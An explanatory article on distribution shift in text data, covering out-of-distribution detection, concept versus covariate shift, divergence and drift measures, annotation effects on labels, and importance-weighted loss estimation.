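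More parameters helped mainly with new classes. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, even the smallest scored about 99 when the test texts came from another dataset. When the texts were unfamiliar kinds of banking request, the score rose from 89.1 for the smallest model to 95.6 for the largest, and fine-tuning raised the smallest model's score to 96.4. LLaMA could still mistake a question about the balance on the user's bills for one about their bank balance.

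Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, found that a text's raw probability can be worse than useless. They fine-tuned a model on long newsgroup posts and tested it with single sentences from film reviews. Raw probability scored 0.8 out of 100, almost exactly the wrong way round, because a short text has fewer tokens whose probabilities multiply together. They then divided the probability under the original model by the probability under the fine-tuned one:

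S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A high ratio means that the text is more typical of language in general than of the fine-tuning data. The ratio scored 100 on the same pair, but 86.6 on spam text messages, where raw probability scored 96.0. This may be because spammers misspell words on purpose, so their messages aren't very typical of language in general either.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, but *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* still uses both the LLaMA results and the ratio in its account of text detection. Confidence is still not a dependable signal. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, the classifier was tested on 10,000 texts from domains it had not trained on, and for 99.4% of them it gave a probability of at most 5% or at least 95%, which leaves very few intermediate values for calibration to use.

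All of these studies define "in-distribution" by the smaller dataset used for the task. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that for models trained on text from across the web, the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution text has become unclear.

### Hard cases

The same change in a text collection can correctly be called concept shift or covariate shift, depending on what the model takes as input. In 2002 Peter Turney pointed out that "unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot and a complaint about a car's steering. Suppose that 80% of film reviews containing the word are positive, but only 10% of car reviews containing it are. Moving from a collection where 90% of the reviews containing the word are about films to one where 90% are about cars lowers the positive share of those reviews from 73% to 17%. If the input x is only the presence of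 the word, p(y|x) has changed, which is concept shift. If x is the whole review, the shift is covariate, because "the plot is unpredictable" keeps the same label and reviews like it become less common.

The example also fits poorly with Arora and colleagues' split between semantic and background features. "Unpredictable" is associated with the label, so it should be a semantic feature. But whether it is good or bad depends on "plot" or "steering", which the split would treat as background, and the two parts are supposed to be independent. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives a clearer example, a negative word that becomes slang for something positive. An identical sentence can then get a different label ten years later, which is concept shift even for a model that takes every word as input.

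Adding "not" can be either a semantic shift or a background shift. In one test, people made the smallest edits that would reverse the verdict of a film review. Arora and colleagues class this as semantic shift, although the edits introduce no new class. In another, a program added "and false is not true" to sentences in an inference dataset, which doesn't change their meaning and counts as background shift. Density estimation and calibration both detected the changes poorly. Density estimation scored 53.5 on the edited reviews and 44.5 on the inference sentences, while calibration scored 63.7 and 60.5.

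The second test was designed to exploit a habit of the crowd workers who wrote the data. Michel describes how, when asked to write a sentence that contradicts another, they often just added "not" or "never". This associates "not" with the label "contradiction", so by the formal definition it is a semantic feature even in sentences where it doesn't determine the label.

A faithful paraphrase in another dialect is a background shift, at least for people who understand both dialects, because the verdict stays the same. For example, one reviewer writes "I'm not going to watch it again", and one from Glasgow writes "Ah'm no gonnae watch it again". A model may not understand both. Michel mentions a system that translated "good morning" as "attack them", which he attributes to dialect.

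Finally, two inference datasets can use the same label names but apply them by different standards. SNLI and MNLI both use "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", and Arora and colleagues treat the move between them as background shift. The accuracy of a model trained on SNLI fell from 90.1% to 77.9% on MNLI. Some of that drop may be because MNLI covers more genres, and some because its sentences are harder. But annotators can also disagree about how to label a pair such as "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic". An annotator who assumes that both sentences describe the same event will choose "contradiction", and one who doesn't will choose "neutral". If the annotators of two datasets differ on points like this, part of the drop is concept shift. Detecting it would require giving the same pairs to both groups, because it wouldn't be visible from the label names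 or accuracy figures.

### Grading a shift in text

The severity levels of ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs, depend on alterations that can be made in measurable amounts without changing the label. Alterations to text rarely meet both conditions. Deleting the single word "not" from "I'm not going to watch it again" reverses the verdict, whereas the Glasgow version changes four words out of seven and keeps it. "Once was enough" also keeps the verdict, though it shares no words with the original. The number of altered words therefore doesn't limit how much or how little the meaning changes. Michel attributes the difficulty to the lack of a standard measure of distance between sentences. Robustness guarantees for images rely on defining a small change to the input, which is hard to do for text.

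Still, an experimenter can alter text by degrees, misspelling 1% of the words, then 5%, then 20%, and most texts will keep their labels. The objection that text has no severity scale is therefore partly wrong. Some labels will change, since a single wrong letter can turn "I'm not going to watch it again" into "I'm now going to watch it again". The scale also needs a standard of correct spelling. Plank repeats Jacob Eisenstein's question about whose norm programs that clean up spelling should follow, when "labor" and "labour" are both right somewhere. And as Michel points out, scrambling letters within words doesn't cover all the peculiarities of language on the internet.

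Paraphrasing can change more of a text, but someone has to check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning, and there is no obvious way to measure how large the change is. Dialect rewriting is better controlled. In 2023 Caleb Ziems and colleagues released Multi-VALUE, which applies grammatical rules from 50 dialects of English to standard sentences. If a rewrite keeps the meaning but accuracy falls, the change in grammar caused the drop, because the topic, author and date stay the same. Comparing news with Reddit cannot isolate the effect of grammar in this way. However, the rules leave out the words and subjects that dialect speakers choose.

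Michel calls shifts of this kind local, because one can produce them by transforming examples one at a time, and contrasts them with global shifts such as a move to a new source. Local shifts are good for finding out which property a model is sensitive to. They don't predict what will happen when many properties change together, and 10% misspelling can't be compared with 10% dialect grammar. (The levels of blur and fog in ImageNet-C aren't comparable with each other either.)

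For larger differences, researchers resort to ranking kinds of text by how unlike the training data they seem. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a tool for building text classifiers, uses four grades, which run from new classes in a familiar category, through new categories and other datasets, to computer-generated gibberish. Text that seems more different is not always easier for a model to detect. Baran and colleagues trained classifiers on seven categories of news headline, and their best method scored 80.1 at detecting real headlines from other categories. The same method scored only 67.6 on nonsense headlines made by drawing words at random from those used in each familiar category, though any reader would find these stranger.

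## Measuring and describing the difference between two text collections

Text has no natural scale of severity, but researchers can still quantify how far apart two collections are. Ideally they would compare the probability of every possible text under the two distributions. Nobody knows those probabilities, which is one reason Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, consider shift in language hard to measure.

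The probabilities of whole texts can't be estimated by counting, because almost every text longer than a few words occurs only once. If 2,000 different reviews from one website are split at random into two halves, no review appears in both. The halves are then as different as two collections can be under a measure that treats each review as a separate item, even though they come from the same distribution. Researchers therefore compute distances from representations of the texts, such as word counts or embeddings, all of which lose some information.

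Whether the omission matters depends on the purpose. Participants in *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare language models' outputs, often talked about the "distribution" of outputs but had no shared, precise definition of the word. One wondered whether stories with different plots are similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

### Word frequencies

The simplest stand-in is a list of how often each word occurs. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two such lists, P and Q:

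KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/P(w)]

KL(Q‖P) is the average number of extra bits per word needed to encode text from Q with a code designed for P. Suppose there are only three words, with P = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and Q = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Then KL(Q‖P) is infinite, because the third word occurs in Q but never in P, while KL(P‖Q) is 0.5 bits.

In practice, each collection nearly always contains words that the other lacks. The usual fix is to give unseen words a small probability, but the divergence then depends on the probability chosen. If the third word has a probability of 0.001 in P, taken from the second word, KL(Q‖P) is about 1.7 bits. If the probability is 0.000001, the divergence is about 4.2 bits.

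Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing each list with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M = (0.5, 0.375, 0.125) and the two KL terms are 0.208 and 0.104 bits, so JS, their average, is about 0.156 bits. JS is the same in both directions and always lies between 0 and 1 bit.

Word frequencies reflect changes in topic and vocabulary. They ignore word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same frequencies. They also ignore meaning, so replacing "happy" with "ecstatic" changes them as much as replacing it with "gearbox". BLEU, a machine translation score that Seegmiller and Preum also use, counts shared word sequences, so it captures some word order but doesn't recognize synonyms.

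### Telling the collections apart

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise which collection a text came from, then test it on texts that it has not seen. In 2006 Shai Ben-David and colleagues turned the classifier's error rate ε into a distance, now known as the proxy A-distance:

d = 2(1 − 2ε)

With equal numbers of texts from each collection, a classifier that guesses at random has an error of 50%, which gives a distance of 0, and a perfect classifier gives a distance of 2.

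In the three-word example, a classifier that sees a single word should assign the second word to P and the third to Q, and can only guess for the first. Its error is 37.5%, which gives a proxy A-distance of 0.5. If each text instead has 20 words drawn independently, all but 0.3% of the texts from Q contain the third word, which never occurs in P. The classifier is then almost always right, and the distance is close to 2. The JS divergence is still 0.156 bits because the word frequencies have not changed. With long texts, the proxy A-distance can therefore be near its maximum for collections that differ only modestly, so it can't rank larger differences above them.

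A classifier may also rely on something trivial. If only one of two websites ends every review with "Verified purchase", the distance is 2 even if customers write the same things on both sites. But a classifier that receives only word counts will miss a difference in word order. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), a study of how to tell whether a model was trained on a particular set of texts, uses the classifier's ROC-AUC instead of its error rate. Its classifier learns from scratch, so pretraining data can't influence the measurement.

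### Distances between representations

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues also introduced in 2006, needs no classifier. It uses a similarity function k, called a kernel, to compare texts within each collection and across the two:

MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2E[k(x,y)]

Here x and x′ are random texts from one collection, y and y′ are random texts from the other, and E denotes an average. If the collections have the same distribution, texts are as similar across them as within them, and the result is 0. For text, researchers usually calculate k from embeddings. With the simplest kernel, which multiplies two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products, MMD is the distance between the collections' average embeddings, or centroids.

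If each of the three words has an embedding unrelated to the others, MMD² in the example is 0.5 + 0.375 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.125. If the second and third words share an embedding, it is 0. That result is right if the two words are "awful" and "terrible", but badly wrong if they are "good" and "bad", which occur in similar contexts. Comparing centroids also misses changes in spread, for example when reviews become more extreme in both directions but their average stays the same. Other kernels can detect such changes.

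Distances between embeddings have no natural unit, so *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares them with the distances between well-known collections of web text. Over the years, the centroid of a single collection moved by about the distance between two different collections, DCLM and Nemotron, in 2013. Readers who know those collections can learn much more from this comparison than from a bare number.

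Perplexity measures how poorly a language model trained on one collection predicts a text from the other. It is the reciprocal of the length-averaged score that Arora and colleagues used for detection. Because the model predicts each token from the ones before it, perplexity can reflect unusual grammar and word order. But low perplexity shows only that a text is predictable. A model based only on word frequencies in P assigns probability ½ to each of P's two words, so texts from P have a perplexity of 2. A collection that only repeats the first word also has a perplexity of 2, although its JS divergence from P is 0.311 bits, twice that of Q.

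Pretraining causes a further problem, because few texts have high perplexity under a model trained on much of the web. When Seegmiller and Preum measured shift in the prompts people send to language models, perplexity barely distinguished the shifted collections from random samples of the same pool. They suspect pretraining is the reason.

MAUVE, which Krishna Pillutla and colleagues designed in 2021 for comparing machine text with human text, combines embeddings with KL divergence. The program turns every text into an embedding, groups the embeddings into clusters, and counts what share of each collection falls into each cluster. This gives two short lists of frequencies, P and Q. It then mixes them in every proportion,

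R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q,

and for each λ between 0 and 1 plots exp[−c KL(Q‖R_λ)] against exp[−c KL(P‖R_λ)], where c is a fixed constant. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve, which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for lists that hardly overlap. (At λ = ½ the mixture is the average M from JS divergence.)

MAUVE falls both when new kinds of text appear and when old kinds disappear. It does not detect changes within a cluster or anything that the embeddings omit. Its value also depends on the sample size and the number of clusters, so it needs a baseline. When Seegmiller and Preum compared samples of 1,000 prompts, random samples from the same pool scored 0.96 on average. Of the measures they used, MAUVE best separated shifted collections from random samples.

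### Several numbers instead of one

Since each measure omits something, some researchers report several. In *How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2023) used four numbers to describe the shift in each of eleven tasks, most of them about arguments and opinions. To measure separability, they grouped the embeddings of all the texts into two clusters and checked how well these matched the training and test sets, where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect match. The other three numbers compare the two sets' average readability, average length in words, and class proportions. The table shows four of the tasks.

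| Task | What changes | Separability | Readability difference | Length difference | Label divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the quality of arguments | Topic | 78.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Classifying product reviews | Product group | 52.7 | 6.5 | 60.5 | 0.0 |
| Identifying a writer's stance | Source dataset | 86.7 | 2.7 | 60.8 | 70.8 |
| Identifying a commenter's stance | Language | 0.05 | 16.6 | 6.6 | 0.6 |

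Only the stance task with three source datasets has large differences in meaning, length and class proportions at once. A distance computed from the texts would not show the large change in class proportions.

The last row shows how much a distance depends on the embeddings. Separability was practically zero even though the test comments were in a different language from the training comments, because the multilingual embedding model gives sentences with the same meaning similar embeddings in any language. Whether the collections are far apart for a classifier depends on whether it also works in both languages. The readability difference in this row is doubtful because it was calculated with the Flesch formula, which was designed for English.

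### Vocabulary, structural and semantic drift

*Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) divides the shift between texts, which it calls "drift", into three linguistically meaningful parts. The method scores each new text against the training set, and the scores can be used to predict whether a model will get that text right.

Vocabulary drift concerns content words, mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It is the average surprise of a text's n content words, given how often they occur among the content words of the training set:

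vocabulary drift = −(1/n) Σ log P_train(w)

This measure gives a small difference between "The student ate the sandwich" and "A sandwich was eaten by a student", but a large one between "The dog was happy" and "The beagle was ecstatic", despite their similar meanings. Chang and colleagues intended this result because models are often sensitive to word choice even when the meaning hardly changes.

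Structural drift ignores the words and considers only their parts of speech. A simple model learns from the training set which part of speech tends to follow the previous four, and the drift is its average surprise over the m words of the new text:

structural drift = −(1/m) Σ log P_train(tag_i | tag_(i−1), …, tag_(i−4))

The sentences "Yesterday, I was surprised by a dog" and "Usually, she is recognized by the audience" have nearly the same structure but share almost no words.

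Semantic drift is meant to detect words that keep their spelling but change their meaning, as "sick" can mean ill or excellent. (It is unrelated to semantic shift in the sense of new classes.) For each content word found in both the new text and the training set, Chang and colleagues calculated the average cosine distance, which depends on the angle between embeddings, between the word's embeddings in one and its embeddings in the other. They then averaged over the words. The embeddings came from RoBERTa before fine-tuning, and a word's embedding varies with the surrounding sentence. The measure covers only one kind of change in meaning. It doesn't capture the similarity between "I saw the doctor" and "I took a trip to the hospital", because it never compares different words.

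The three measures overlap somewhat, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.50.

To test them, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on three sets of English data:

- Amazon reviews from 43 product categories, with up to 100,000 reviews in each
- Amazon reviews from each year between 2001 and 2015, where they tested each model only on later years
- the inference dataset MNLI, which has five kinds of source for training and ten for testing, including government documents and telephone conversations

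For each model, a logistic regression uses the drift scores to predict whether the model's prediction for a text will be correct. The regression is fitted only on labelled texts from the model's own domain, and averaging its predictions over another domain gives the model's expected accuracy there. Earlier methods needed labelled data from several domains.

In the table, the error columns give the error in predicted accuracy as a percentage of the error from assuming that accuracy won't change. The ranking columns show, as ROC-AUC in percent, how well each measure ranked texts by whether the model got them right. All values are for texts from outside the training domain.

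| Measure | Error: products | Error: years | Error: inference | Ranking: products | Ranking: years | Ranking: inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JS divergence of token frequencies | 98.4 | 106.2 | 118.8 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 50.3 |
| Cross-entropy of token frequencies | 71.4 | 97.3 | 96.8 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 51.2 |
| Embedding distance, before fine-tuning | 93.6 | 91.8 | 107.5 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 50.8 |
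| Vocabulary, structural and semantic drift | 52.4 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 60.1 | 59.6 | 53.1 |
| Embedding distance, after fine-tuning | 81.9 | 236.7 | 141.9 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 68.3 |

The three drift scores together predicted accuracy best on all three datasets, with an average error 16.8% below that of the best earlier measure. Embedding distance after fine-tuning was much better at ranking individual texts, but its error in predicting accuracy was about twice as large. For example, one MNLI model scored 87.9% on telephone conversations and 84.1% on fiction. The drift scores predicted its accuracy on fiction to within 0.9 points, while the fine-tuned distance was off by 7.2. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend the fine-tuned distance for flagging doubtful texts and the drift scores for estimating accuracy. Only the drift scores can be used when a company gives access to a model's outputs but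 not its internals.

The improvement is real but small in absolute terms, because the shifts did little harm to accuracy. On average, accuracy fell by 1.04 points between product categories, 0.20 points between years and 1.83 points between MNLI sources, and in many cases it rose. Based on these averages and their spread, a prediction of no change would typically be off by roughly 1.5 points for product categories, 0.6 for years and 3.4 for MNLI sources. Using the drift scores reduces these errors to about 0.8, 0.5 and 2.8 points.

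It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from dividing drift into three kinds. Vocabulary drift alone did slightly better than all three for products, and semantic drift alone did slightly better for inference. Across years, each of the three alone did worse than assuming no change, and only the combination did better. The design also favoured measures that consider only the inputs, because Chang and colleagues kept positive and negative reviews equally common everywhere. This removed the change in class proportions that González and colleagues found between books and electronics.

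### Explaining a shift in words

A distance doesn't show what has changed. In tables, the change can be described in terms of the columns. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (Stein, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains a shift as a set of changes that would move the old data towards the new, such as "add three years of education", and scores each explanation by how much of the distance it removes. One standard method removed 87% of the distance between low earners and high earners in a census table, but partly by changing people's sex. A version that treated men and women as separate groups removed 86.6% by changing age and education instead.

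To apply the method to text, Stein and colleagues first turn each text into a list of the words it contains. An explanation then consists of words to remove and words to add, and the program puts the added words at the beginning of the sentence. Given a harmless online comment about medicine and a target collection of toxic comments, one explanation added "shooter" and "stupid". This describes a difference in vocabulary, but nobody would write the resulting sentence, and the topic has changed along with the tone. (For images, their program writes a caption, edits its words and generates a new picture from the result, so explanations of shift in images have the same difficulty.)

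Analysts can also choose more meaningful features in advance. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) compares human and machine writing on attributes such as formal language, neutral tone and technical references. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents statistical tests that identify the groups for which a model got worse and the variables responsible. These tests are mainly for tables. On online comments, the overall tests can detect a drop in accuracy using only embeddings, but the detailed ones work only if the analyst specifies a list of concepts, which means guessing beforehand what changed.

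Language models can do the guessing. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, gave GPT-3 five texts from each of two collections and had it complete a sentence about how they differ. They repeated this with different samples until they had 60 candidate descriptions. A second model, the verifier, then compared 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection, and judged whether the description was truer of the text from the second. The system kept the five candidates with the highest classification accuracy:

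CA(h) = E[h(x₁,x₀)],

where h(x₁,x₀) is 1 if the description fits x₁, from the second collection, better than x₀, from the first. The method is thus another way of telling the collections apart, except that people can read the classifier.

The test used 54 pairs of collections that people had already described. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 without fine-tuning or a verifier produced a description close to the human one for 7% of the pairs. Adding fine-tuning and a verifier raised this to 61%, and a 175-billion-parameter model reached 76%. The authors rated the descriptions themselves, without knowing which system had produced each one. The best system's description had mostly the same meaning as the human one in 31 of the 54 cases and was only close in ten more.

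Some of the descriptions corrected what researchers believed about their data. Several papers had used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can distinguish subjective from objective sentences. The system described one half of SUBJ as quotes from film reviews and the other as plot summaries, and the paper that introduced the dataset confirms these sources. For two inference datasets, the system described SNLI's sentences as being about pictures more often than MNLI's. SNLI's sentences do come from image captions, which a distance between the two datasets would not have revealed.

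However, one short sentence can't cover every difference between two collections, and people disagree about what some descriptions mean. Zhong and colleagues give the example "this sentence is offensive", which annotators from different backgrounds interpret differently.

Two collections may also differ in many ways that don't interest the user. In a follow-up, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added a stated goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They define the validity of a description as

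V(h) = E_A[T(h,x)] − E_B[T(h,x)],

where T(h,x) is the certainty, between 0 and 1, that the description is true of text x. If 30% of patients' reports on drug A clearly mention paranoia and 10% of those on drug B do, the validity is 0.2. The system proposes descriptions from one half of the data, and people check them on the other half. On 300 artificial problems that also contained an irrelevant but conspicuous difference, such as the language of the texts, stating the goal made the system correct 12% more often. Its discoveries are still only correlations. Patients on drug A may mention paranoia more often because doctors prescribe it to people who were already paranoid.

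Later work tries to avoid the cost of having a language model read everything. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a much longer list, in this case 65,536 entries, most of them zero. Each entry tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs, and another language model labels it. To compare two collections, the paper counts how often each entry is active in each and reports the largest differences. This gives text something like the columns of a table, although the labels can be wrong.

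The method partly recovered known differences in the genre of film descriptions and the tone of chatbot answers. It scored 0.75 and 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the reported difference is the same as the true one and 0.5 means the two are related. It cost between half and an eighth as much as relying on language models alone, and the differences it reported were larger. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares a modified version of the method with simpler prompting and disputes the method's advantage. It is therefore unsettled which approach describes differences better, but neither needs the analyst to list the concepts beforehand.

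One advantage of text over tables is that it can reveal differences a table has no column for. In the move from California to Puerto Rico, no analysis of the original columns could have identified English proficiency as a difference, because the table didn't record it. Texts by the same people would probably contain signs of their proficiency, and a program that proposes descriptions could find them.

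### Can a distance predict harm?

A distance computed from the inputs alone cannot measure a change in how they are labelled. In the earlier example, flipping the labels of a random tenth of the reviews lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, but every distance between the two sets of texts is exactly 0.

Even when the labelling stays the same, the distance between two collections may not show whether accuracy will fall or rise. The classifier's accuracy fell 12 points when the reviews changed from mostly short to mostly long and rose 12 points when they changed the other way, but the JS divergence between the two mixes of length is 0.278 bits in both cases.

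Theory gives an upper limit on the harm, which Ben-David and colleagues proved in work following their 2006 paper:

target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

Here d is a distance between the inputs, closely related to the proxy A-distance, and λ is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on the two collections. If the labels in the target are all reversed, any classifier that is right on one collection is wrong on the other, so λ is 1 and the limit is useless. Nobody can estimate λ without labels from the target. Even when λ is small, the formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so a large distance may come with no loss of accuracy.

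Chang and colleagues' regressions can do better than this because they use labels from the original domain to learn which kinds of text the model gets wrong. They then estimate how much of that text the new collection contains. This works under covariate shift if unfamiliar texts in the new domain are about as difficult for the model as equally unfamiliar texts in the original domain. Chang and colleagues leave changes in p(y|x) to future work.

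Other tests of whether performance falls more as distance grows have given contradictory results. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated text on the output of language models they had not been trained on, and compared the loss in ROC-AUC with three distances between embeddings. Contrary to the paper's expectation, ROC-AUC tended to fall less on the more distant models, although the correlation for one of the distances was not statistically significant. This may be because text far from the machine writing used in training can also be far from human writing, which makes it easy to recognise as machine-written.

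For tables, *TabMF* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.933 between its distance and the average loss of accuracy on nine TableShift tasks. This is impressive given that Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between shift gaps and their own measures of shift, but nine tasks are very few. Seegmiller and Preum found that shift and loss both grew over time. Shifts between groups of users were slightly smaller by MAUVE but came with about twice the rate of losses, although this comparison used reference models that were constructed differently.

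Labelling texts from the new setting avoids these problems. If a classifier's accuracy is around 86%, labelling 400 random new texts usually gives an estimate within about 3.4 points of the true accuracy, whichever kind of shift has occurred. Getting within one point takes about 4,600 labels. For shifts as mild as those between Amazon's product categories, predicting accuracy from the texts alone could therefore avoid the need for thousands of labels, as long as the same review would still get the same label.

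## Shifts that the text does not show

Some researchers think it reasonable to assume that a text would get the same label in any dataset. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, write that one may assume no concept shift for images and text, because what makes something look like a dog doesn't change between datasets. They contrast this with tables, where the COVID-19 pandemic changed what people bought. Zeng and colleagues also consider covariate shift the dominant kind in language.

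Both papers are about tables, and neither tests the assumption on text. The assumption is plausible for some labels, since an article about a football match counts as sport whoever reads it. But developers also train models to recognise hate speech, toxicity and sentiment, which readers often disagree about.

### The same tweets under different instructions

Researchers can test whether p(y|x) stays the same by collecting labels for the same texts under different conditions. Because p(x) is fixed, any difference in the labels beyond chance comes from a change in p(y|x).

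In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) collected labels for 3,000 tweets using five layouts of an online form. They randomly assigned 917 annotators to the layouts and gave them all the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language. Three annotators labelled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
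| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The average probability that a tweet is labeled "hate speech" varies by up to 6.7 points depending on the layout annotators see, even though the tweets are the same. Kern and colleagues call this variation "researcher-induced concept drift" if the layouts are equally valid, and noise if each tweet has one true label. Concept shift is a change in the probability of a label given the text, so the variation is concept shift in either case.

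The differences in layout seem to have done the models little harm, however. Kern and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each layout. The models were no better at predicting labels from their own layout than labels from the others. But with only three labels per tweet and a balanced accuracy of about 70% for hate speech, an effect of a few percentage points would be hard to see.

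Guidelines can make a much larger difference than layout. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the same 200 posts to three groups of 20 annotators. One group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, and two annotators from this group agreed 73.9% of the time on average, about as often as if every post had split the group 17 to 3. Agreement was 93.7% in a group with detailed guidelines and 72.5% in a group with only a short definition. After correction for chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, the scores were 0.20 for personal feeling, 0.78 for detailed guidelines and 0.15 for the short definition.

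The study measured agreement, not how many labels the guidelines changed. Still, agreement could not have risen so much if each post had kept the same probability of being called hateful. Two companies with different content policies could each get consistent labels from their annotators and still label the same posts differently.

A dataset's labels also depend on the beliefs of the annotators its creators happened to recruit. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts, five of which expressed prejudice against Black people. The higher a person scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found those five posts (correlation −0.57). The correlation for political conservatism was −0.44. More conservative annotators were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. The same pattern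 for racist beliefs appeared in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts.

Researchers increasingly use language models as annotators, but this does not remove the problem. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the tweets from the earlier layout experiment under 12 task designs. The designs varied whether the model answered the two questions together and in what order, whether it received tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it had to state its confidence. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design. On average, GPT-5.4 labeled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labeled 39.8%, so the two must have disagreed about at least a fifth of the tweets on average.

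Repeating a run does not reveal this. When Reiter and colleagues reran the same model with the same design, the median chance-corrected agreement was 0.91, but it fell to 0.76 when they changed the design. No single correction would work for every model either, because batching raised the share of texts labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. Across task designs, the models' shares had a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 points across the five layouts for human annotators. This comparison may overstate the difference, since the model designs and human layouts varied different things. Even so, a developer who trains a classifier on one model's labels and tests it on another's can introduce a concept shift without changing the texts.

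### Facts outside the text and content lost in the representation

The correct answer to a factual question can change as well. "Who is the prime minister?" has different answers in different countries and years. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) found that about 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used question-answering dataset, depend on when or where someone asks them. Models trained on past data lost roughly 15 points of accuracy on questions asked in the present, even when they could search an updated collection of documents. Those models are old, but the questions are still incomplete without a date or place. Adding both would turn much of the concept shift into covariate shift, because the same question asked in 2021 and in 2026 would be two different inputs.

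Lin and colleagues build on this idea. They assume that the relation between inputs and labels would be stable if a model had access to everything relevant, so apparent changes in that relation come from hidden variables. They distinguish two sources of these variables.

The probability of a label given the input, p(y|x), can change when the label depends on information missing from x. This information may be outside the text, such as who wrote it, who labelled it and what the writer intended. A slur can be friendly between members of the group it refers to and abusive from anyone else, even in an identical message. The information may also be in the text but missing from the model's representation of it. A representation that only counts words can't distinguish "not bad, good" from "not good, bad". If one phrase becomes more common and the other rarer, p(y|x) stays the same when x is the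 full text but changes when x is the word counts.

These two sources require different solutions. A better representation can recover lost content, but it cannot identify an annotator from a text that contains no information about who they are.

### Importance weighting and the doubly robust estimate

Suppose that a developer has labelled texts from a source distribution P and unlabelled texts from a target distribution Q, and wants to know a model's average loss on Q. The loss can be any measure of error, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let X be the text, Z the relevant facts outside it, and ℓ the loss. Importance weighting estimates the target loss from labelled source examples:

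L = E_P[α(X,Z) ℓ], where α(X,Z) = Q(X,Z)/P(X,Z)

This is the reweighting used earlier for short and long reviews, except that the weights now also depend on facts outside the text.

The doubly robust estimate adds an outcome model g, which predicts the loss on each example:

L_DR = E_Q[g(X,Z)] + E_P[α(X,Z)(ℓ − g(X,Z))]

The first term is the predicted loss on the target, and the second uses the labelled source examples to correct that prediction. The estimate is right if either the weights or the outcome model is correct.

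The review example shows how this works. The classifier's loss was 0.1 on short reviews and 0.3 on long ones, while the share of short reviews fell from 80% to 20%. The true target loss is therefore 0.26. Suppose that the weights are right, at 1/4 for short reviews and 4 for long ones, but the outcome model predicts 0.2 for every review. The estimate is still right:

0.2 + 0.8 × 1/4 × (0.1 − 0.2) + 0.2 × 4 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.26

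If the outcome model is right but all the weights are wrongly set to 1, the correction is 0 and the estimate is the first term, 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26. If the outcome model and the weights are both wrong in these ways, the estimate is 0.14, the loss on the original data.

In practice, a developer cannot compute α(X,Z) or g(X,Z), because the facts in Z are unknown and the model has only a representation of the text, h(X). Lin and colleagues call estimates based on h(X) "short" and those based on all the variables "long". The short estimate is reliable only if the hidden variables don't bias it.

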